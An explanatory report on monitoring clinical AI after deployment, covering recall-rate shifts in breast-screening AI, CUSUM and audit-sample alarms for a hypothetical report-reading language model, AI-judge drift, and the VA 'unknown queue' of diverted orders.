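The share of cases left out was 9.7% at one service and 17.3% at the other, so a hospital can't plan its staffing from an average. Exclusions also reduce the work saved by replacing one of two human readers with AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same AI on 50,000 past cases from two London centres. It excluded 4,354 of them (8.7%), which would still have needed both human readers, so the number of human readings before arbitration fell by 46% instead of 50%.

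A case that never reaches the AI is harder to notice than one the AI refuses. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers a different AI, Mia, in Aberdeen. Mia did not read 1,260 examinations (10.4%) because they fell outside its criteria. The images of another 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached it because an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity. These women would not appear on a list of the cases Mia refused, so a service also has to count the women it screens.

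The error did no apparent harm, since two people read every woman's X-rays anyway. It seems to have occurred roughly at random, because the human recall rate was almost the same in the affected and unaffected groups (4.2% and 4.4%).

Failures can also cluster at one site. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* that one site in a Swiss screening programme had an X-ray machine that was incompatible with the programme's chosen AI until September 2023. That site accounted for 4,256 of the 28,016 examinations in their data. If the programme had already replaced its second readers with the AI, the site would have needed all of its second readers back.

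### What the screening software could not do

English services manage screening through software called the National Breast Screening System (NBSS). At the time of the study, NBSS could not automatically accept results from an AI. It also required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not provide.

This didn't matter for the silent test. A separate computer at each service checked NBSS for new clinic lists, fetched the images, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent everything to the AI. In routine use, the AI's results would have to be sent back to NBSS, as would any refusal, so that NBSS could trigger a second human read.

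Paper worksheets were another obstacle. Eight of the nine services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed used them to show which reading step came next, and staff valued them as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result. An AI can't mark a worksheet, so unless someone else does, a case it has rejected could look like one it hasn't reached yet.

There would be enough time to redirect refused cases, because the AI typically finished 17.7 minutes after the woman's X-rays, while the first human reading typically came 2.08 days after them. NHS rules would also have to change, because they require both readers to be human.

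### A threshold set on old data

Kelly and colleagues set the AI's threshold separately for each service, using screening data from 2016. After about two weeks, they checked how many women the AI would have recalled and then made the threshold stricter.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
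| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

In the team's earlier test on past cases from five services, the AI recalled 6.5% of women and first readers recalled 5.5%. In London, the AI scored 3,678 women at the original threshold. At the rates in the table, it would have recalled about 440 of them, while first readers recalled about 175.

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After one adjustment, the AI just met this target at Service 1, but its rate at Service 2 was still 5.3 points above the first reader's.

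The team also wanted fewer than 2.5 times as many arbitrations as with two human readers. Arbitration is slow, and Warren and colleagues count each one as five ordinary readings. When they replaced the second reader with the AI on past cases at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose 2.4-fold, from 891 to 2,158, before any shift in recall rate. An AI that recalled nearly twice as many women as expected could easily overwhelm the arbitrators.

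### Why each output looked normal

Suppose the AI gives a woman's X-rays a score just above the threshold and marks a region in her left breast. The output has every required field, so it passes a schema check. The marked region exists in the image, so it also passes a simple anchor check. A radiologist looks at the region, sees harmless tissue and dismisses it.

That case is not unusual. First readers recalled between 3.8% and 5.3% of women, but the services found cancer in only 73 of 9,266 (0.79%), so most recalls in ordinary screening are false alarms. One more false alarm would not show that the threshold was wrong. The fault became visible only when someone counted the recalls and found that they came to about 12 in every 100 women instead of six or seven.

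A quarantine that judged each output separately would therefore have released them all.

### Why the team watched recalls instead of accuracy

A recall rate is available as soon as the AI has read the images, and a few weeks of data are enough to reveal a large change. Service 1 had 1,358 cases at the original threshold. With that many cases, if the AI's true recall rate had been 6.5%, chance alone would rarely have pushed the observed rate above 8%. The observed rate was 11.3%, which is clearly too high to be due to chance.

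Accuracy is much harder to measure. Only about 11 of those 1,358 women would be expected to have a cancer that screening could find. If the share of cancers the AI detected had dropped from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about one more cancer, a difference indistinguishable from chance. Even with all 73 cancers from the study, an estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

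Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the AI with human readers in any one group of women, with a margin of five points, requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate the London services found cancer, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

The silent design made accuracy even harder to judge, because nobody called a woman back for tests if only the AI had flagged her. If she had cancer, it would probably not have been found during the study's three months of follow-up, and the AI's correct decision would have counted as a false alarm.

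Some of these cancers appear later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening visit and the next. They are the best evidence of what screening missed, but they are so rare and slow to emerge that a screening service relying on them to detect a bad threshold would wait years. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports on a trial of 105,934 women, in which the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93).

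A change in the recall rate can be hard to detect from weekly figures. If a service screens 400 women a week and its true recall rate is 5%, the weekly rate will often vary between 3% and 7% by chance. Combining several weeks of data, for example in a CUSUM chart, makes a lasting change easier to see.

Recall rates also depend on how many of the women are attending for the first time. In the older data, first readers recalled 11.8% of these women, because there were no earlier images for comparison, and the AI recalled 7.1%. The published totals imply rates for returning women of about 4.5% for first readers and 6.4% for the AI. About 14% of the women were first-timers. If 40% were first-timers one week, first readers would recall about 7.4% of all women and the AI about 6.7%. The AI would seem to have shifted to recalling fewer women than first readers, even though neither had changed how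 they assessed the images.

### Different machines, different scores

The cause of the London shift is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues point to eight years of changes in equipment, in the women attending and in human readers, who had become less likely to recall healthy women.

Their older data strongly suggest that the X-ray machine affects how often the AI recalls women. Among women examined on Hologic machines, the AI recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 examined on the older Lorad Selenia. The London rates of 11.3% and 12.3% are close to the figure for the newer machine. But each machine was used on different women, so the gap may not be entirely due to the equipment.

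To compare machines from three manufacturers, Blum and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms from the Swiss programme. The AI scores each case from 0 to 100. They first used a threshold of 23 for all machines, then separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

| Machine | Women flagged, shared threshold | Women flagged, own threshold | Cancers flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold |
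|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 12.9% | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 17.2% | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 8.4% | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

With the shared threshold, an alarm only for high recall rates would have gone off for Siemens and GE. Philips would have looked best because its recall rate was close to that of human readers, but the AI was missing a third of the cancers there. A monitoring system therefore needs a lower limit on the recall rate as well as an upper one.

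An update to the AI can change its decisions on individual examinations without much change in the total number given the highest risk score. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the AI Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave its highest risk score to 10.1% of them and the newer version to 10.7%, a difference that a screening service might not notice.

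The two versions gave the top score to partly different women. Of 737 cancers found at screening, the newer version raised 58 to the top score and dropped 11 from it. Of 200 interval cancers, it raised 23 and dropped 24, so the number with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89. The newer version was better overall at picking out cancers found at screening, but it also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy (963 of 3,071, up from 774).

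### When a new threshold fixes the problem

Moving the threshold works if a change in equipment raises everyone's scores by a similar amount. The AI still ranks women with cancer above women without it, so a higher threshold can separate them about as well as before.

The London results fit this explanation. The AI's AUROC, which measures this ranking, was 0.98 for individual breasts both in the past cases and in the silent test. Both figures count only cancers found around the time of screening, so they don't show whether the AI became worse at spotting cancers that people miss.

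With a new threshold for the Philips machine, the AI caught four more cancers but still missed eight of the 35, while the programme's human readers had missed two. The scores themselves separated cancers from healthy tissue less well on this machine. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, though they can't rule out other causes, such as image quality. They chose and tested their thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results with separate thresholds probably make the AI look somewhat better than it is.

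A new threshold can also make the overall recall rate look right while hiding a problem on one machine. Suppose a service X-rays half its women on an old machine, where the AI recalls 6.3%, and half on a new one, where it recalls 10.9%. The service raises the shared threshold until the overall rate falls from 8.6% to 6.3%, which might leave the rates at 4.6% on the old machine and 8.0% on the new one. The AI may then miss cancers on the old machine that it would have caught before.

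A target based on human readers' recall rate can also shift. At Service 1, the AI's adjusted rate of 6.7% met the target because first readers were by then recalling 4.7% of women. At their earlier rate of 3.8%, the limit would have been 5.8% and the AI would have missed the target.

For these reasons, the log should keep the AI's version, its score for every case, the threshold in force, and the X-ray machine and its software version. Kelly and colleagues could plot what the AI would have recalled in the later weeks if they had left the original threshold in place. A hospital that stores only "recall" or "no recall" can't do this.

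Ideally, a hospital would check the threshold before any change to the equipment goes live. In Aberdeen, the developer of Mia advised recalibrating it before the study, but de Vries and colleagues lacked the time and approvals. They used thresholds from older local data and paused all changes to the X-ray machines while the study ran. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of an update to the machines' software between the two studies.

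A hospital can't put off such updates forever. De Vries and colleagues suggest X-raying realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms, before and after an update. If the AI's scores for the same phantom change, the cause must be the equipment or software, not the patients. Laboratories use control samples in much the same way, though a phantom can't represent every kind of breast or cancer.

Blum and colleagues recommend that the programme stop using the AI on any machine where no threshold gives acceptable results. Every woman X-rayed on that machine would then need two human readers again, as women with implants already do.

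## Telling a mass failure from a quiet drift: a worked example

In this hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model to read CT reports and fill in the follow-up list. The model produces 400 outputs a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. On a normal day, validation checks quarantine 2% of them, or 8. A fault could raise that number, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the hospital needs more than one kind of alarm.

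### How much a normal day varies

The number of outputs held each day will vary around an average of 8. If each output has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.8. On about four days in five, the count will be from 5 to 11.

A control limit is a value that the count should rarely cross unless something has changed. Engineers conventionally set it three standard deviations from the average, which here gives 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4, so the alarm goes off when the checks hold 17 or more outputs in a day. In normal operation, that would happen by chance about once every 300 days.

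Three standard deviations below the average is a negative number, so the formula gives no lower limit, but the hospital can still set one. A day with at most one held output would occur by chance about once every 350 days. It could also mean that the anchor check has stopped running and the software is failing open.

### A mass failure in the first hour

At 9:00 one morning, a faulty software update causes 60% of outputs to start failing. The service produces about 17 outputs an hour, so about 10 fail in the first hour, compared with an average of 0.34 in a normal hour.

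Nobody needs to wait for the daily total. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever 5 or more outputs fail in an hour. The chance of this in a normal hour is:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(17, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(17−i), for i from 5 to 17

C(17, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 17 outputs fail. The sum is about 0.000016, which at 24 hours a day works out to one false alarm roughly every seven years. After the faulty update, the alarm has a 99.7% chance of going off within the first hour, and it typically goes off after about half an hour.

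The hourly rule is much worse at catching a smaller jump. If the update made only 10% of outputs fail, the rule would have about a 2% chance of going off in any hour, and the average wait would be around two days. A running daily count would reach 17 after about ten hours. The two alarms take almost no resources to run, so the hospital can use both.

### When outputs never arrive

An update that cuts the connection to the model produces no failures at all, and 71% of normal hours have none either.

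To tell the two apart, the hospital can match outputs to reports. Within, say, 15 minutes of a report's arrival, the software should have a released output, a held output or a recorded error for it. Otherwise, the software should add the report to a list of missing outputs and alert someone when the list grows.

Counting outputs without matching them to reports is simpler and would reveal a complete outage, but it would probably miss a partial one. If one of ten scanners lost its connection, the hourly total would fall from about 17 to 15, which is well within normal variation. Matching would find every missing report from that scanner.

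### A rise from 2% to 3%

Now suppose the share of outputs that fail rises from 2% to 3%. The checks then hold an average of 12 outputs a day instead of 8. The chance of holding 17 or more on any one day is only about 10%, so the daily limit would take about 10 days to trigger an alert.

The limit is slow because it judges each day separately. Three days of 14 held outputs are more suspicious than one, but the limit treats each of them as normal. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) carries the excess from one day to the next:

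S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of outputs held on day t, S(t) is the running total, and k is an allowance subtracted every day. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later problem.

*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) sets the allowance, k, half the expected shift away from the normal average. Here the expected shift is from 8 to 12, so k is 10. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. In this invented run, the failure rate rises on day 4.

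| Day | Outputs held | Held minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | +5 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| 8 | 12 | +2 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | +4 | 13 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the sixth day of the higher rate, although no single day comes near 17. Once the rate is 3%, the total rises by an average of 2 a day, and the alarm takes an average of 5 to 6 days to go off, about half as long as the daily limit takes.

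### How often the CUSUM is wrong

A faster alarm is no improvement if it also goes off more often for no reason. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay estimate the average time between false alarms with a formula that Siegmund published in 1985:

Interval = (e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / (2K²)

K is the distance from the normal average to the allowance, in standard deviations: (10 − 8)/2.8 = 0.714. The value of b is the alarm level in standard deviations plus a correction of 1.166: 10/2.8 + 1.166 = 4.74. The result is about 840 days.

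That figure is too optimistic for this service because the formula assumes that the daily counts follow a normal distribution. Counts of rare events are skewed, so very high days, which set off false alarms, are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

For count data, *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) recommends a Markov chain calculation, which works out the chance of moving from each possible running total to every other. In its example, this gave nearly the same answer as simulation and was about 300 times faster. For the invented service, the calculation predicts a false alarm about every 370 days if the alarm is raised when the total reaches 10, and about every 570 days if the total has to exceed 10.

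The CUSUM still performs better than the daily limit. It gives a false alarm about every 370 days rather than every 300, and it detects the rise in about half the time. Raising the alarm level from 10 to 15 would make false alarms much rarer but delay detection to about 8 days. Prathapan, a research fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), presents a tool called AIM-CU that can do these calculations for a hospital. Given an acceptable false-alarm rate, it works out the settings and estimates the detection delay.

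These delays apply only if the rate jumps to 3% and stays there. If it rises gradually over several months, the CUSUM will be slow to signal until the rate passes 2.5%, where the average count equals the allowance. At a steady 2.3%, Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of nearly two months.

### When outputs get worse but still pass

Suppose a new clinic joins the service, and its style of report causes the model to miss more nodules. Among outputs that pass the checks, the share that miss a nodule rises from 1% to 2%. The checks still hold 8 outputs a day, so no alarm on held outputs will detect this fault, however the hospital tunes it.

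Declines of this sort can last for years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes. A format check would miss this drift because a wrong probability is still a valid number in the right field.

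The most direct remedy is an audit sample. Suppose reviewers check 10 randomly chosen outputs from the 392 that pass each day. The table shows how long they would take to find an error, assuming they recognise every error they see.

| Passed outputs that are wrong | Average wait for the first error | Time for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 6 days |
| 1% | 10 days | 30 days |
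| 0.1% | 100 days | 300 days |

Reviewers read about one in 39 of the outputs that pass validation, so they see about one in 39 of the wrong outputs that pass, whatever the error rate. Rare errors take longer to find. The 3/*n* bound for audits that find no errors follows from the same reasoning.

Finding one error doesn't show that anything has changed, because the service made errors before the new clinic joined. Reviewers would need to check roughly 800 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 10 checks a day, that would take 80 days, during which the service would release about 310 more wrong outputs than at the old rate. At 50 a day, it would take 16 days.

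Auditing outputs that look risky, such as those for large nodules, may find more errors, but it can't estimate the error rate among all passed outputs. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend reviewing a random sample and analysing high-risk samples separately. They also want the automated verdict hidden from reviewers, and cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

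### Faster signals that need interpretation

Clinicians already correct some outputs as they work, and the software can count these corrections without giving them anything extra to do. If radiologists normally change 4 follow-up entries a day and start to change 8, something is probably wrong. A fall from 4 to 1 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model has improved or that the radiologists have stopped checking. The count also excludes errors that nobody noticed, such as a nodule missing from the output.

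Another option is to monitor the model's inputs and outputs without judging whether any output is right. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's research programme on this. By monitoring inputs, Clalit noticed that a new test kit had shifted its laboratory values. In the invented service, the hospital could track the length of the reports, the clinic they came from and how often they contain the word "nodule".

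On the output side, suppose the model normally records a nodule in 28% of reports. If it begins to miss one more nodule in every 100 reports, the rate falls to 27%. Over four weeks, the service would record about 3,024 nodules instead of 3,136. The difference of 112 is more than twice the standard deviation of about 48, so the hospital might notice the change in four weeks rather than the 80 days the small audit would need.

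If the model records fewer nodules, the patients may have fewer. But if the word "nodule" is as common in the reports as before, the drop suggests a problem with the model.

Input monitoring can also miss a change in the model itself. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, given the same radiology exam questions several months apart, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Rerunning stored reports through the model, as a laboratory runs control samples, would be more likely to reveal such a change.

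### Matching the alarm to the fault

The table sorts the faults by how fast they develop and whether the checks can see them.

| | The checks can see it | The checks can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | An update makes 60% of outputs fail. The hourly count finds it within an hour. | A new model version overlooks nodules in one part of the report. Rerunning a fixed set of old reports could find it the next morning. |
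| **Gradual** | Failures rise from 2% to 3%. The CUSUM finds it in about a week. | More and more reports arrive in an unfamiliar style. Audits, clinicians' corrections and input monitoring may find it in weeks or months. |

The checks can't detect a sudden fault such as a broken connection, because it leaves nothing to check. They also can't detect the sudden shift in recall rate in London, where each output looked normal and only the total was wrong.

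A hospital that watches only its quarantine rate covers only the left-hand column. The right-hand column takes people's time, so it's the part a busy department is most likely to drop.

### When an AI judge does the auditing

Some developers use an AI judge, a second model that grades the first model's outputs against written criteria, to review more outputs than people can read. The judge also makes mistakes, and high agreement with clinicians can hide them. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with 100 constructed notes. The judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 45 of the 50, but if only five are unsafe, it catches none.

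The judge can also change after the hospital has tested it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a random sample of cases and that hospitals run a CUSUM on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. They haven't tested the proposal. Suppose clinicians in the invented service review 20 outputs a day and normally disagree with the judge on one. If disagreements double to two a day and the CUSUM's allowance is 1.5, the total rises by only half a disagreement a day, so the alarm would be slow unless the hospital paid for more reviews.

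An alarm also wouldn't identify the cause, which could be a change in the judge, the model it grades or the mix of patients. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to separate the first two. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. Because the examples never change, a decline in the graded model can't affect those scores. If the scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

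Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has drifted, one after each rescored example, with a starting stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. A CUSUM gives no such guarantee, since it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

If the alarm on the fixed examples comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the software identifies the judge as the cause. In the main experiments, which used no clinical material, the software did this correctly in all 60 runs where Li replaced one version of the judge with another. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the software was correct in 110 of 120 runs, with the limit set at 300 items.

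Li also tested a common shortcut, running a standard significance test on recent scores every time a new one arrives. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate when run once, but it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed when it was run continuously. A hospital that checks its dashboard every morning and investigates anything "significant at 5%" will also accumulate false alarms, though more slowly.

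As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, fixed examples can't show whether the judge is still reliable on the patients the hospital sees now, so clinicians also have to review new cases.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The false-alarm figures for the invented service assume that failures are independent, but retries can make them dependent. Suppose each held output has failed three attempts, and the log counts every attempt as a separate failure. The daily average becomes 24. An engineer who treats the failures as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 4.9 and set the limit at 39. But 39 failures are only 13 held outputs, and a day with at least 13 occurs by chance about every 16 days. The hospital should count each output once, and run a separate CUSUM on first attempts so that successful retries don't hide a decline.

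Failures also tend to come in clusters. A scanner that drops a field will probably do so for several patients in a row. If failures in the invented service came in independent groups of four, the average would still be 8 a day, but the standard deviation would be 5.7 instead of 2.8. The daily limit of 17 would then raise a false alarm about every 19 days instead of every 300. To avoid this, the hospital can measure the day-to-day variation in its own records instead of relying on the formula.

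Small services have too few failures to detect a drift quickly. A clinic with 20 outputs a day needs 20 days to produce the 400 outputs that the invented service produces in one. If it updated the same CUSUM each time it reached that many, it would take around 110 days to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. The clinic might do better to pool its data with other clinics that use the same model, or to accept that it can detect only large changes.

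A change in the mix of cases can raise the failure rate even when nothing is wrong with the software. Suppose 1% of routine outputs fail and 5% of emergency ones do, because doctors write emergency reports in a hurry. If a quarter of cases are emergencies, the overall rate is 2%. Over a holiday weekend, half the cases may be emergencies, and the rate rises to 3%.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by calculating how many failures to expect from each day's cases and setting that day's allowance accordingly. With 200 routine and 200 emergency outputs, the expected number of failures would be 2 + 10 = 12, and the allowance would rise from 10 to 14. But the adjustment can hide a real fault. If a software update makes emergency outputs fail more often, and the hospital recalculates the expected rate from recent data, the alarm will not sound.

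### Counting by rule, site, device and model version

Suppose one of the ten scanners develops a fault, and 10% of its 40 daily outputs fail instead of 2%. The service's total rises from 8 failures a day to about 11, so the daily limit of 17 would take more than two weeks to trigger an alarm. A separate daily limit of 5 for that scanner would trigger one in about three days.

Li found the same effect in the tests on AI judges. When a decline was mild and affected only one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when the budget for checking tripled.

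The hospital should at least be able to break its counts down by the rule the output failed, the site, the device and the model version, because each breakdown points to a different cause. If one rule accounts for the whole rise, someone may have changed that rule. If all the failures come from one model version, the hospital can go back to the previous version.

But tracking more counts produces more false alarms. With a limit of 5, a false alarm would occur about every 850 days for one scanner, but about every 85 days across ten. Li compensates by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm when there are more counts. A hospital could do the same, or set automatic alarms on only a few counts and check the rest only when one of those alarms goes off.

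### Why a threshold from another hospital may fail

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found that alarm thresholds that worked well elsewhere, such as those a vendor might offer, may not transfer. They used a CUSUM to monitor a model for a widening gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. They tested it in 48 runs on simulated patients, covering 16 diseases in three versions of the population, with one deliberate shift in each run.

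Roy and colleagues set the alarm level as a multiple of the normal variation in each run. At six standard deviations, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 shifts, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. The disease made little difference to these results, but all 27 false alarms came from one version of the population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another.

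Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Raising it from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but also reduced the shifts caught from 41 to 38. The seven shifts that went undetected at every setting all came from the population with the most variable baseline, where the rule had set the highest alarm level and the shift was already hardest to see.

The study monitored a fairness gap, not held outputs, and three simulated populations are too few to show how often this happens. But the invented service would have a similar problem if the hospital had estimated its average of 8 held outputs from only eight days of records. An estimate from so few days is typically off by about 1. If the true average were 9, false alarms would come about every 75 days instead of every 840, according to Siegmund's formula. Sixty days of records would reduce the typical error to less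 than 0.4. Roy and colleagues advise operators to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, set the threshold on local data and repeat the process when the patient population changes.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should know the error rates of their monitoring as well as those of their AI. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. In their view, most existing monitoring is manual and sporadic, and clinicians may notice a decline in the AI's performance only after it has harmed patients.

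A "statistically valid" method, in their sense, states its assumptions and limits how often it raises a false alarm or misses a real change. They want separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model performs worse. The performance test checks whether the decline exceeds a margin the hospital chose in advance as clinically important.

The margin is needed because a busy service can detect changes too small to matter. The invented service produces 36,000 outputs in 90 days. At that volume, a rise in the quarantine rate from 2.0% to 2.3% from one quarter to the next would be statistically significant, but it would add only about one held output a day, which the hospital may decide not to investigate.

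Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that testing performance requires correct answers for comparison, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also limit their argument to predictive models and exclude language models. For a model that writes follow-up entries, someone first has to decide what counts as a wrong entry, then read enough entries to estimate the error rate.

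## The Veterans Affairs "unknown queue": diverted orders nobody saw

An alarm on a quarantine is useful only if somebody knows the quarantine exists. In October 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. By June 2021, the software had diverted more than 11,000 medical orders, such as requests for X-rays and follow-up appointments, to a holding list called the "unknown queue", which the staff did not know existed.

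The unknown queue worked as a quarantine because it held orders that had failed a check, although the software that diverted them was not AI. The fullest account is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

### How an order disappeared

To order a follow-up appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a drop-down list. Each type of order worked only with the locations Cerner had matched to it in the software, but the list showed every location in the hospital. If the clinician chose an unmatched location, the software accepted the signed order and displayed it as successful, then sent it to the unknown queue. The clinic's schedulers never received the order, so they didn't book the appointment and had no reason to ask about it.

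VA OIG concluded that the queue worked as Cerner had designed it. The software detected orders it couldn't deliver and kept them instead of losing them, but it wasn't designed to alert the people who needed to know.

Patients noticed first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner's help desk. The next day, Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 of them, left over from moving radiology orders out of the old system. The hospital could have found them without waiting for patients to complain by matching each order to an appointment. It could check for lost AI outputs the same way, by matching each output to a report.

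By the end of June 2021, the total had reached 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 other orders, including those for heart tracings, referrals and appointments in surgery, neurology and physical therapy.

### The patients behind the orders

In June 2021, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals, began reviewing the diverted orders for harm. Its clinicians made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events.

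| Level of harm | VHA's definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 |

The assessments covered about 12% of the diverted orders, so the full number of harms may be higher. The inspectors relied on VHA's data and did not verify it independently.

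One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the veteran's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

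Some cases that VHA classed as minor involved long delays. In March 2021, a doctor ordered diabetes education and treatment for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes. The appointment took place 14 months later, after someone entered a new order. By then, another doctor had diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. VHA classed cases only by the effect of the delay, and VA OIG does not claim that the delay caused the kidney disease.

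### Sixteen months without a direct view

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Spokane switches to the new system |
| 28 October 2020 | A technician reports the first lost order |
| June 2021 | VHA begins its review of harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing unmatched locations from the list |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds a warning for clinicians who choose an unmatched location |
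| 11 March 2022 | VHA can produce its own report of the queue |
| 16 May 2022 | Inspectors find 206 orders in the queue |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 |

Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a user forum since 2014. One of the company's leaders told the inspectors that every customer has such a queue and must work through it. But the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA any usable information about it before the switch.

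For more than 16 months after the first report, hospital staff could not view the full queue themselves, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily list. A VA briefing in February 2022 called this unsustainable for future hospitals.

VHA's safety staff rated the queue's potential harm as major in severity and frequent in occurrence, and the problem as very difficult to detect. Rating detectability is useful for any quarantine, because a fault that nobody can see has more time to harm people.

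VHA staff told VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, about the harm in November 2021, and he forwarded the information to the head of the records programme in December. In April 2022, the programme head told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients.

### Clearing the queue by hand

To redirect a held order, hospital staff had to cancel it and enter it again with a matched location. Until September 2021, the list they had to pick from still contained unmatched locations.

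The review of harm took even longer. The first reading of the 1,286 orders took more than 400 hours, or about 19 minutes per order, and physicians spent almost 56 more hours on a second reading of some of them. A hospital leader estimated that hospital staff then spent 597 hours reviewing the cases themselves and carrying out the orders that patients still needed. From November 2021 to early May 2022, monitoring and managing the queue took another 165 hours, or about six hours a week.

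Staff also had no quick way to find the urgent orders. A hospital leader told the inspectors that clinicians could judge an order's priority only after reviewing it in the patient's chart. A delay could cause anything from a scheduling inconvenience to a serious worsening of disease.

According to Cerner, the Spokane queue held an average of 1,221 orders in December 2020. If a clinician needed five minutes to open each chart and judge the urgency, reviewing that many orders would take about 100 hours, and a suicidal patient's follow-up could be the last one the clinician reached. One patient had 29 orders in the queue, so a list organized by order rather than by patient could also hide how much care a single person was missing.

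Some of the information needed for a rough ranking was already in the orders. The psychiatrist's order specified a follow-up in four weeks, so software could have moved it up the list as that date approached. But even VA's ordinary scheduling queue had no filter for the date by which a patient needed care, according to the *EHRM Sprint Report* (2023), by a team VA set up to fix the new system's most serious safety problems.

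### How an AI quarantine could repeat this

The faults in Spokane did not depend on the type of item in the queue. The examples in the table are invented.

| What Spokane lacked | The same fault with AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Someone responsible for the queue | Held follow-up entries go to a folder that the AI vendor set up, and each department assumes that another one checks it |
| Notice to the sender | The radiologist's screen shows "report processed", so she assumes that the nodule is on the follow-up list |
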